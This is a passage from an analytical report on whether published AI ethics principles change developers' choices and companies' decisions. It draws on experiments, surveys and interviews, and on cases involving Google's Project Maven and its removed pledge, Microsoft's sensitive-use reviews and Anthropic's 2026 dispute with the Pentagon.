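The questionnaire also left out the pressures of a real job, since participants lost nothing by choosing the stricter answer. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of people who work in software development, 14 of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. These are small groups, but if a code doesn't change choices when the stricter answer has no downside for the participant, it is unlikely to change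 them on its own when that answer delays a launch.

### Experiments since 2018

In a study closer to real work, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (*Biased Programmers?*, 2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from details on a job application. About four fifths were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers.

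Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, and another received representative data. The third received the unrepresentative data with a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, along with a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. The researchers then ran the engineers' algorithms on 20,000 people whose scores they knew.

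Better data reduced bias the most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered, but it did little to reduce systematic errors, which were the subject of the reminder. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Those who understood the paper may also have been more skilled programmers who might have reduced bias without it.

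The reminder is a reasonable proxy for a line in a list of principles, such as Google's objective of avoiding unfair bias. It seems to have made engineers more careful in general without solving the problem it was about.

Longer training has had clearer effects, though on students' judgments about their own coursework. In *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students*, Qi (2026) randomly assigned sixteen classes in Zhengzhou, China, to either four weekly 90-minute sessions on information ethics or their usual lessons. The sessions covered common AI ethics principles, and students debated realistic dilemmas.

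Before and after the course, 240 students wrote answers to six dilemmas about using AI in their studies. Two raters, who did not know which students had taken the course, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The trained classes improved by about 0.35 points more than the others, and about 0.23 points of that advantage remained four weeks later. The test measures what students recognise, judge and intend, and Qi does not treat it as evidence of conduct. The result may differ from that of the ACM experiment because these students had six hours of teaching and argument instead of a few minutes' reading, but the design cannot show which part of the course worked.

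Working developers seem to rarely raise ethical issues unprompted. Den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for precision medicine*, ran online design exercises with 20 people who build machine learning tools for health care. Working in groups of four, participants wrote their ideas on virtual sticky notes. They first planned a research project on why people with prediabetes develop diabetes, then designed a tool for a health system to address the problem. The instructions contained almost nothing about ethics. Social and ethical issues appeared in 3% of the notes for the first task and 7% for the second.

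For the third task, the researchers repeated the second but told participants that they were also patients of that health system. The share rose to 29%. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so some of the rise could be because groups had already written down their technical ideas. But the number of ethical notes also rose, from 10 to 23, even though the groups wrote far fewer notes overall. Asking people to imagine themselves as patients clearly changed what they talked about. The experiment did not test whether they would have built a different tool. One participant called the patient's perspective a "major conflict of interest" that could bias the model.

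There is less evidence on checklists and toolkits in workplaces. Rattay and colleagues, who followed a technical team using an ethics toolkit in a major European city's administration, write that little is known about how such tools affect their users. They found that the toolkit made moral problems more visible and left staff less sure who was responsible for decisions.

A company could run a randomized trial by choosing at random which project teams must complete an ethics checklist, then comparing what the teams ship. If the checklist raised the share of projects that add a safeguard from 20% to 30%, the company would need about 290 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company might launch enough small features for such a trial, but no developer releases enough of its most capable models to study release decisions this way.

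### Design workshops with developers in Germany

Christina Cociancig, Hendrik Heuer and Andreas Breiter reached a much more positive conclusion. They ran workshops in which AI developers in Germany designed prototype tools for hypothetical uses, and analysed the discussions using established AI ethics guidelines. *AI Ethics Unwrapped* (2025), an announcement from Heuer's institute, the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), reports "a strong influence of ethics on design decisions". Developers added technical measures to their designs to benefit users and others the tools would affect.

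This need not conflict with the ACM result, because the studies asked different questions. Cociancig and colleagues looked at whether ethical concerns of any origin shaped a design, while McNamara and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the code itself. Developers can care about privacy without having read a code, and reading one changes nothing if they would have protected privacy anyway.

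The tasks also differed. Workshop developers can invent a solution that serves everyone, such as keeping a human in charge of decisions about people, whereas the ACM participants had to pick one of two actions. The workshops followed value sensitive design, a method that builds attention to human values into the design process, so the format encouraged ethical discussion. Developers working on a hypothetical product also have no customer waiting for it, and they don't have to find the money or time to build the features they add, such as privacy protections.

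*AI ethics unwrapped* (Cociancig, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that draws on the same research, describes qualitative workshops and interviews. Neither the dissertation nor the announcement mentions a comparison group that designed the same tools without the ethical framing. Such a group would have shown how much the format mattered. The dissertation also reaches a more guarded conclusion than the announcement, that developers engage with ethical values in "context-specific ways" that depend on their own motivations and on the interests of users.

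### Who knows the principles, and who says they use them

The broadest recent survey is *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), which covered 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Among the 307 with experience developing AI, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy as an AI ethics principle, 89% with transparency and 88% with accountability. The least familiar principle was democracy and the rule of law, at 76%. About 68% said they always or often considered AI ethics principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did.

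Managers were the most familiar with the principles. Security and privacy specialists were the least familiar with most of them, though not with privacy. Yet 92% of these specialists said they considered at least some of the principles at least occasionally, about the same share as managers. The share was lower among developers (85%) and requirements analysts (75%), who specify what a product must do. The 92% figure is rough because only 13 specialists were in the experienced group. Among about 270 respondents, role accounted for about 3% of the variation in familiarity but 16% of the variation in how often people said they considered the principles. Baldwin and colleagues infer that the norms of a role and an organisation shape practice more than knowledge does.

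Europeans were on average the least familiar with every principle except privacy, where they matched North Americans. This regional difference disappears after strict correction for the number of tests. Europeans were more likely than others to say they considered privacy and the rule of law during development. Among managers, North Americans were the most likely to report that their company had an AI ethics committee (57%), and Europeans were the most likely to report that it had ethics guidelines (64%).

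Baldwin and colleagues attribute Europeans' attention to privacy partly to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. If they are right, some of the reported use of privacy, the best-known principle, is compliance with a law that companies would have to follow even if they had published no principles.

### Why stated use is weak evidence

A developer who thinks about fairness on every project but always ships the original design could truthfully answer "always" to the survey's question. People also tend to give answers that make them look good, so den Braven and colleagues watched developers work instead of asking them directly about ethics.

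Baldwin and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI laws and governance initiatives also said they considered ethics more often. Each additional point of familiarity was associated with about a third of a point more on the five-point scale for frequency. The researchers conclude that such knowledge "drives ethical practice", but the causation could run the other way, since people whose jobs involve ethics reviews have to learn the rules. The correlation may also partly reflect respondents who choose high numbers on every scale.

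About 65% of the developers who answered the question said that their company conducts ethics-related risk and impact assessments, but they may have been describing quite different practices. One of them described regular security and compliance checks, and another wrote only "Peer reviews". Wiener's point about meaning-in-use applies to these answers.

A paper's ethics statement may not reflect what the researcher actually considered. When Baldwin and colleagues asked AI researchers what they consider when writing these statements, one replied, "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences". Only twelve people answered, and this was one of them, but a count of published ethics statements would include that researcher's papers.

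In the ACM experiment, 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour is definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. But 42 chose to write the software that cheats an emissions test, including at least 37 of those 100.

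## What happens to ethics principles inside a company?

Interviews with developers and ethics staff suggest that a company's principles rarely settle a decision directly. Someone has to turn a word such as "fair" into a requirement, choose a way to measure it, and persuade whoever can stop a launch. Staff without formal power often do this work, and they often fail. Many companies have made the process more formal since about 2023, but staff still report that it comes second to shipping products.

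### A credit model that lent less to women

*The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) describes a developer who worked on a model for deciding how much a bank should lend each customer. The bank gave credit cards to people who had never borrowed before, so the model had no repayment records and relied on demographic data. The developer analysed the results and found that the model was lending far less to women than to men.

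Griffin and colleagues do not say whether the bank had published any AI principles. If the bank had promised to be fair, staff would have had to take several steps before the promise could affect the model.

Before a principle can change a decision, someone has to turn it into a requirement that staff can check. *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024) describes how an outside auditor turned the drug company AstraZeneca's principle "Fair" into two statements. Under the first, the company endeavours to use robust, inclusive datasets. Under the second, it treats people fairly and equitably in the design, process and outcomes of its AI systems. A reviewer can look up which datasets a team used, but the second statement still contains the word "fairly", and neither specifies how large a gap between women and men would be too large.

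Staff would then have needed a measure of fairness. Disparate impact compares how often a model approves each group, while equal opportunity compares how often it approves the people in each group who would repay. Suppose 75 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay a loan, and the model approves 60 of those men, 40 of those women and nobody else. It passes on equal opportunity because it approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group. But it approves women only two-thirds as often as men, so it fails on disparate impact if the bank requires their approval rate to be at least 80% of men's.

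The real bank could have compared its lending to men and women immediately. It could not have measured equal opportunity until customers began to repay, and it would never have learned whether the people it refused were good borrowers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found that people who want to use fairness software often do not understand how such measures differ. Engineers also want a target. When an ethics worker recommended fairness software to them, they asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?", according to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). Often there was no clear answer or legal standard.

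Finally, someone with authority would have had to change the model or hold it back. The developer took the finding to the boss, who replied, "Ah, it is what it is," and the objection went no further. The developer recalled that staff were not supposed to say what the model was doing and could only blame "the algorithm".

### Decoupling

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work, arises. Organisations adopt many departments, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. But general rules often fit particular cases badly. Enforcing every rule and inspecting every result would slow the work down and create a public record of inconsistency, so managers keep the formal structure and let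 staff work around it.

In decoupled organisations, managers delegate to professionals and inspect little, goals stay vague, and nobody looks closely at data on results. Hospitals, for example, report that they treat patients and try to ignore how many they cure. Staff settle conflicts informally, so getting along with people becomes a valuable skill.

Decoupling doesn't have to be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan say that people in organisations that decouple assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and often work hard behind the scenes to make things succeed. They take no position on whether decoupling makes an organisation more or less effective.

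Their main examples are schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to judge. A technology company can judge part of its work precisely by its revenue and number of users, but it has no agreed measure of fairness. We should therefore expect managers to control product work closely and ethics work loosely.

Ali and colleagues draw on later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell to separate two forms of decoupling. A bank has a gap between policy and practice if it promises fairness but nobody tests the credit model. It has a gap between means and ends if staff test the model and file the report, but the bank still lends less to women. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second gap because its results are hard to measure and much of the pressure comes from outside the company. Counting completed fairness reports would not reveal this gap.

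### Persuasion without power

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and observed industry workshops and training programmes. Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff, but the staff had trouble getting the teams to act on their recommendations.

Launch dates were one obstacle. Leaders set them to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided how to spend each team's time and money. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any large change would delay the launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

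Companies also judged teams by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that harm on the platform would cost more money than slowing the platform down, but never saw evidence that concrete.

Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

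Ali and colleagues call staff who do ethics work inside companies "ethics entrepreneurs", because their position does not bring them support and they have to win it. One worked out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure that person attended when the results were presented. Others built easy-to-use automated tools, or persuaded product managers to pay for ethics work out of project budgets. An interviewee the researchers call Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them "make a better product".

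The norm entrepreneurs whom Finnemore and Sikkink describe also won support by renaming things, but to make a practice sound wrong, whereas Kate renamed a moral problem so that it no longer sounded moral. With the credit model, Kate might have argued that the bank was turning away women who would repay. That argument would fail if stricter treatment of women were profitable, because the bank would then have no product reason to change the model.

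Because ethics staff relied on persuasion, a problem might be fixed on one team and ignored on another. This also put individuals at risk. One interviewee left a company after realising that, if a serious problem came up near a launch, the only options would be to blow the whistle or stay silent. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to prove much, but they suggest that some ethics teams were almost unknown to the people who controlled launches.

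Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, also interviewed practitioners at major companies to learn which organisational structures help or hinder responsible AI work and which they would prefer. Deng and colleagues cite the study among those that describe ethics roles as fragile and insecure, and as an example of staff winning over leaders by pointing to long-term benefits such as customers' trust.

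The people Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted early reviews, money for tasks such as relabelling data, and the authority to require changes before a launch. A few already worked at companies where every project began with a mandatory impact assessment, and any "sensitive use" it identified needed a committee's approval. At the bank, such a rule would have taken the decision about the credit model away from the developer's boss.

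### How much say developers have

The credit model's developer had less power than many other developers. Griffin and colleagues interviewed 40 developers around the world in 2022 and asked most of them whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a system, to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said yes, thirteen said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said no. Seven interviewees described cases in which developers had stopped a project on ethical grounds. Interviewees generally felt that developers had more say before a system was in use than afterwards, and that senior developers had more say than junior ones.

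Twenty-seven of the developers had faced a situation in the previous five years where they did not know the ethical thing to do. Asked where they had gone for help, or would go, fifteen named colleagues and eleven named managers. Nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned an ethics code, which fits McNamara and colleagues' finding that reading one made little difference to developers' choices.

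A principle can still reach developers who never read it. One developer at a company with internal policy experts said that hurried staff "just follow whatever the policy guidance says". That guidance once advised against collecting data on race unless a product needed it. It later asked teams to check that products worked equally well for people of all races, which meant they might have to guess users' race from other data. Teams that followed the guidance could therefore have made opposite decisions about race data before and after the change.

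Four developers knew what was right but could not do it, and three of them, including the one who worked on the credit model, left their team or company as a result. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 54 practitioners, half of whom said they would quit over ethical discomfort with a product. Fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern, or that anyone would listen. Only 13% thought executives should share responsibility for ethical design. The sample was small and recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages are rough.

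### Ethical choices that look technical

Developers may fail to consult a principle because they do not realise they are making an ethical choice. Wu spent about three months in late 2023 observing an AI laboratory run by a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats. The laboratory was building a system to summarise international conferences and answer questions about them. Its manager worried that the system would retrieve a sentence without its context and so present a politician's personal opinion as a country's official position.

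Wu considers this an ethical problem, because users could be misled about what a government had said, but the manager always described it as a matter of performance. The laboratory had already made the system more transparent by adding a button that showed users the passages behind each answer, though the staff discussed such problems in terms of how well the system worked.

Wu concludes that every design decision is both technical and ethical. The evidence cannot establish that, because it comes from one laboratory at a non-profit organisation, where Wu also helped to write instructions for the system. But the conclusion helps explain how developers can make ethical choices while seeing them as purely technical, which interviews tend to miss. At the bank, somebody decided to predict credit from demographic data before anyone had looked at the gap between women and men. That person probably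 saw this as an ordinary modelling decision, and an auditor who arrived later would have had trouble finding out what the alternatives were.

A technical choice can also satisfy a principle without being influenced by it. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about the Australian government's AI principles. One described splitting genomic data across several machines, so that each used only part of a genome. This protects privacy, but the scientist gave a different reason for doing it: "Not because it's safer, but because it's more efficient." A reviewer would record compliance with the privacy principle, although the principle had no effect on the choice.

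Reliability and safety came up in 19 of those 21 interviews, and fairness in only 10. Some of the agency's projects are in areas such as agriculture, where fairness between groups may matter less. Engineers would want a reliable system even without published principles, so frequent mention of a principle is weak evidence that it has influence.

### What has changed since 2023

Deng and colleagues found a clear change between studies from before 2023 and those published since. In the early studies, most fairness testing was improvised, often by one motivated developer or after bad publicity. More recent studies describe dedicated staff, established testing procedures, oversight committees and mandatory checklists. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Some developers call fairness testing "habitual", as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of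 an internalised norm.

Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, so part of the change may reflect who took part. Vaast, whose study is included in the review, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Priorities have changed less. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, practitioners or researchers reported that companies put responsible AI behind other AI work. That total combines all years, so it cannot show whether the problem has eased, but papers from 2024 and 2025 still report it. Teams remain short of staff and time, and small companies struggle more than large ones. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which makes one of the fairness toolkits they discuss, though this does not seem to have softened their account of the obstacles.

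Formal procedures can also meet resistance. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers worked with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI processes. They sat in on governance and project meetings, expecting to help improve the templates, checklists and audits. They found that the more pressing problem was that many practitioners felt little connection to these processes and resisted using them. The study covers only one organisation, but it is one of the few based on watching staff at work.

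Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, likewise concluded from seven interviews and a survey of 51 people that companies do too little to apply ethical guidelines in everyday engineering. About half of the respondents worked in software development generally, so the survey is weaker evidence about AI teams.

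A bank building the same credit model now would be more likely to have a fairness test and a committee to review the result. It might also have to follow fair lending rules. Deng and colleagues report that staff often cite regulation to win support for ethics work, but also that some companies in regulated fields formally required fairness testing and then rarely gave anyone the skills or support to do it.

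### Are principles useless?

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) compares AI development with medicine, where broad principles have long guided practice. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe duties to them. Their profession has a long history of working out what good conduct means, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and penalties for those who fall short. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers lack all of these, so agreement on words such as "fairness" can hide deep disagreement about what to do.

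The credit model case supports much of this argument. The developer worked for the bank and had no professional duty to the women it lent less to. No professional body would have supported the developer in going over the boss's head, and the boss had no licence to lose for ignoring the finding.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles meaningless because people dispute them or cannot apply them, isolated because industry and education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences.

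The interviews support these charges unevenly. Engineers who ask whether the threshold is 80% or 85% do have a problem with meaning, because the principles don't specify a number. But the developer at the bank easily recognised a possible unfairness, and the boss apparently did not dispute it. On isolation, eleven of the developers in Griffin and colleagues' study had received no ethics training, and those trained at work had learned only about research integrity, data security and privacy. Toothlessness has the most support, since objections in many of these accounts failed because nobody had to act on them.

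Defenders of principles can reply that even a vague promise gives staff a basis for objecting. A manager whose company has publicly promised fairness cannot easily call it irrelevant. Principles may also help create jobs that allow people to raise objections. Several studies in Deng and colleagues' review quote practitioners who first saw the importance of responsible AI when their companies introduced internal policies on it.

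Yet people in the interviews seldom seem to use principles this way. The credit model's developer told the boss that the result "might be weird" and did not appeal to any promise. Kate avoided ethical words in the conversation. Staff who need support from leaders tend to cite laws, customers or reputation. Some of them may owe their jobs to their company's principles, but public criticism led companies both to publish principles and to hire ethics staff, so the hiring might have happened anyway.

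Munn's conclusion is therefore too strong, and Mittelstadt's fits the evidence better. A principle can help someone who objects if another person has to answer the objection. If the bank had required a committee to record why it accepted the gap between women and men, the developer could have appealed to a promise of fairness, even one that didn't define fairness precisely. Without such a rule, the boss could simply dismiss the objection.

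### Who agrees to be interviewed

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. Griffin and colleagues found developers through LinkedIn and agreed with them not to discuss specific projects, so the detail about the credit model is unusual. Only seven of their 40 developers worked in the technology industry.

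These samples could bias the findings in either direction. People who left after a dispute have a reason to talk and less to lose, so interviews may overstate how often objections fail. But developers with no interest in ethics are unlikely to volunteer, and Griffin and colleagues think including more of them would have made their findings bleaker.

Interviews also tend to give one side of a dispute. The bank's manager might have taken legal advice, or ordered changes after the developer left. Interviewers rarely hear about a project that nobody proposed because everyone knew it would break the company's principles. Such successes are harder to remember than a rejected objection.

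Researchers have mostly relied on interviews. Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while only two used controlled experiments and nine included participants from Asia. To find out whether a fairness principle changed a credit model, a researcher would need to interview the manager as well as the developer, and see how the bank treated similar models before it adopted the principle.

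## Have ethics principles stopped products or contracts?

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each turned down or withdrawn something and linked the decision to a published text. In most of these cases, staff protest, bad publicity or a business reason could have led to the same decision without the text. The strongest case is Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to give the US military unrestricted use of its Claude models, because the refusal cost the company business and a court later released emails in which the two sides argued over it. The four checks for each case are whether the text came first, whether it required the decision, whether anyone cited it at the time, and whether something else would have led to the same decision.

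### Project Maven and the contracts after it

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known refusal, but the published principles came too late to explain it. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June 2018 that the company would not renew the contract, and Google published the principles six days later. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, describes them as a response to the outcry over Maven. The protest therefore probably led to both the withdrawal and the principles. Executives may have had a draft of the principles in mind, but the petition and the resignations are enough to explain the withdrawal.

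In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, which it had already published, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. But the principles did not require Google to withdraw. They ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and Google had said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The missing certifications might have ended the bid anyway.

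In December 2022 Google accepted a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Its pledge on weapons had not changed. The two contracts differed, but if the pledge allowed the second, it was probably not the main obstacle to the first.

### Google's internal reviews

Google set up a formal review of new projects, products and deals to apply its principles. Six months after Google published them, Kent Walker, its senior vice-president for global affairs, said the company had completed more than 100 reviews, VentureBeat reported. According to 9to5Google, reviewers assessed the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave advice, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases.

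Google said its principles led it to modify research on visual speech recognition, which works out words from lip movements, and to hold back a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their own products. It also paused what it called a "small number" of similar uses.

Google made the facial recognition decision after publishing its principles and presented it as a result of applying them. But no principle banned the service, since the pledge covered only surveillance that violated international norms. Civil liberties groups were also campaigning against Amazon for selling similar software to police, so Google had a reason to stay out of the market regardless of its principles.

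Better evidence comes from a less famous decision in 2020, when Google's cloud division turned down a financial company that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. Reuters reported in 2021 that staff had discussed the project for weeks and concluded that the system could repeat racial and gender biases. Google's principles, then two years old, told staff to avoid creating unfair bias, and the customer was ready to pay. Nobody outside had heard of the project, so Google was not responding to a protest. However, fear of breaking lending law may have played a part. The account also came from heads of AI ethics at the companies Reuters covered, who had an interest in showing that their reviews worked.

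That decision, like the case of the bank whose credit model lent less to women, involved a possible bias in lending. At the bank a single manager could dismiss the objection, but at Google a group had to consider it and reach a decision.

It is unclear how many Google projects received ethics reviews. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* reports that more than 200 employees worked full time on responsible AI practices. But Lemoine, a Google employee, told Tech Brew (2022) that teams that actively sought ethics reviews, such as YouTube and Safe Search, were the exception. Lemoine said these teams get feedback from customers when something goes wrong. This is one employee's impression, but it suggests that complaints led to some of the scrutiny that Google credited to its principles.

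### The pledge Google removed

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had covered weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights. The list was still in place on 30 January (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). When Bloomberg asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post saying that democracies should lead in AI development (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

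In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). It says these should align its work with user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless", which is too harsh because due diligence can expose a problem. But the new wording only obliges Google to follow a process, which can end in approval of contracts that the old list obliged it to refuse.

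Google has since expanded its military work. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December the department launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Lawful uses include weapons, so Google could not have accepted that clause under its 2018 pledge without an exception.

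The deletion did not necessarily cause the contracts. Google had taken Pentagon cloud work while the pledge was in force, and its commercial interest in government customers had grown steadily since Maven. A new administration had taken office two weeks before the change. These factors could have led Google to the same contracts even with the pledge still in place, perhaps with an exclusion for weapons.

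The deletion suggests that the pledge had some force. Google accepted hostile headlines to remove it, which would make little sense if nobody could have used it to obstruct a deal. Even if Google only wanted to avoid being called a hypocrite, fear of that charge is one way a pledge can influence a company.

Staff still object to some military uses. In March 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google employees won a written ban on weapons when they protested in 2018, but those who object to a contract now have no such ban to cite.

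### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft publishes more figures about its reviews than Google does. Its Office of Responsible AI must review any planned system that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions for this "sensitive use" review since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of these recent cases were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences.

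Staff asked for a review in 1,900 cases, but Microsoft's account of the programme doesn't give the number of refusals. The report's case studies are about products that Microsoft released, such as the image generator MAI-Image-2.

Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Outsiders can't apply the four checks to any of these cases without knowing the dates, reasons or customers.

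Microsoft's rules for sensitive uses require staff to notify the Office of Responsible AI and take additional governance steps, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company's answers to an international questionnaire. Microsoft can therefore comply fully without ever refusing a project. Mandatory review still addresses one complaint that ethics staff made in interviews, that product teams consulted them too late or not at all.

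The clearest withdrawal that Microsoft has tied to its rules came in June 2022, when it announced that it would retire facial analysis features said to infer people's emotions and attributes such as gender and age. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had about a year to stop using them. On the same day Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that turn its principles into requirements.

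The Standard requires a system to provide a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. Microsoft explained that experts disagree about what emotions are and about whether a reading that works for one group of people works for another. This is better evidence than JEDI because the withdrawal followed from a fairly specific rule, which Microsoft cited at the time.

But the new version and the decision appeared together, so the people revising the Standard may have had this product in mind. Psychologists had also argued for years that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to feelings, and a careful company could have acted on that research without a Standard. How much revenue Microsoft gave up is unknown. The Standard's most plausible effect was to force a decision on a product that the company might otherwise have sold for longer.

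### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, produced much better evidence because it ended in court. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The order also records that Anthropic's usage policy, the terms customers accept, was looser for the military than for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills without human control.

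Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. The department initially accepted the limits. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

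In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

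At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation that evening and formalised it on 3 March.

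The two limits existed well before the dispute, and Anthropic defended them by name throughout it. The emails and draft contract language also date from the time of the decision. Anthropic had a financial reason to agree to the department's terms, since it stood to lose the agreement and, after the ultimatum, its business with other agencies and with military contractors. The law did not require Anthropic to refuse, because the department was asking only for lawful uses.

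It is less clear that the written policy required Anthropic to refuse. A usage policy binds customers, and Anthropic can rewrite it, as it did when it agreed to drop most of the restrictions. If the policy had decided the matter, all of the restrictions should have survived. Even the two that remained may have been flexible. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

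The convictions of Anthropic's leaders probably set the two limits apart from the rest. Amodei had written about surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay that January, and Anthropic's position was that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. Those convictions could have led Anthropic to refuse even without a usage policy. But the policy gave Anthropic existing terms to defend, so the department had to ask for a change.

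Publicity is another possible cause. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations, and a reputation for principle can help a company sell software and recruit engineers. But a company seeking only good publicity would have had cheaper ways to get it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic. This shows that a leading AI company facing this customer could have signed, but because the companies had different leaders as well as different published principles, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

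Michael has since described the limits as much broader, saying in an interview on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court's account, which neither side disputed, includes only the two limits. According to that account, Amodei also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to an earlier military operation that had used Claude.

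### Where the case stands

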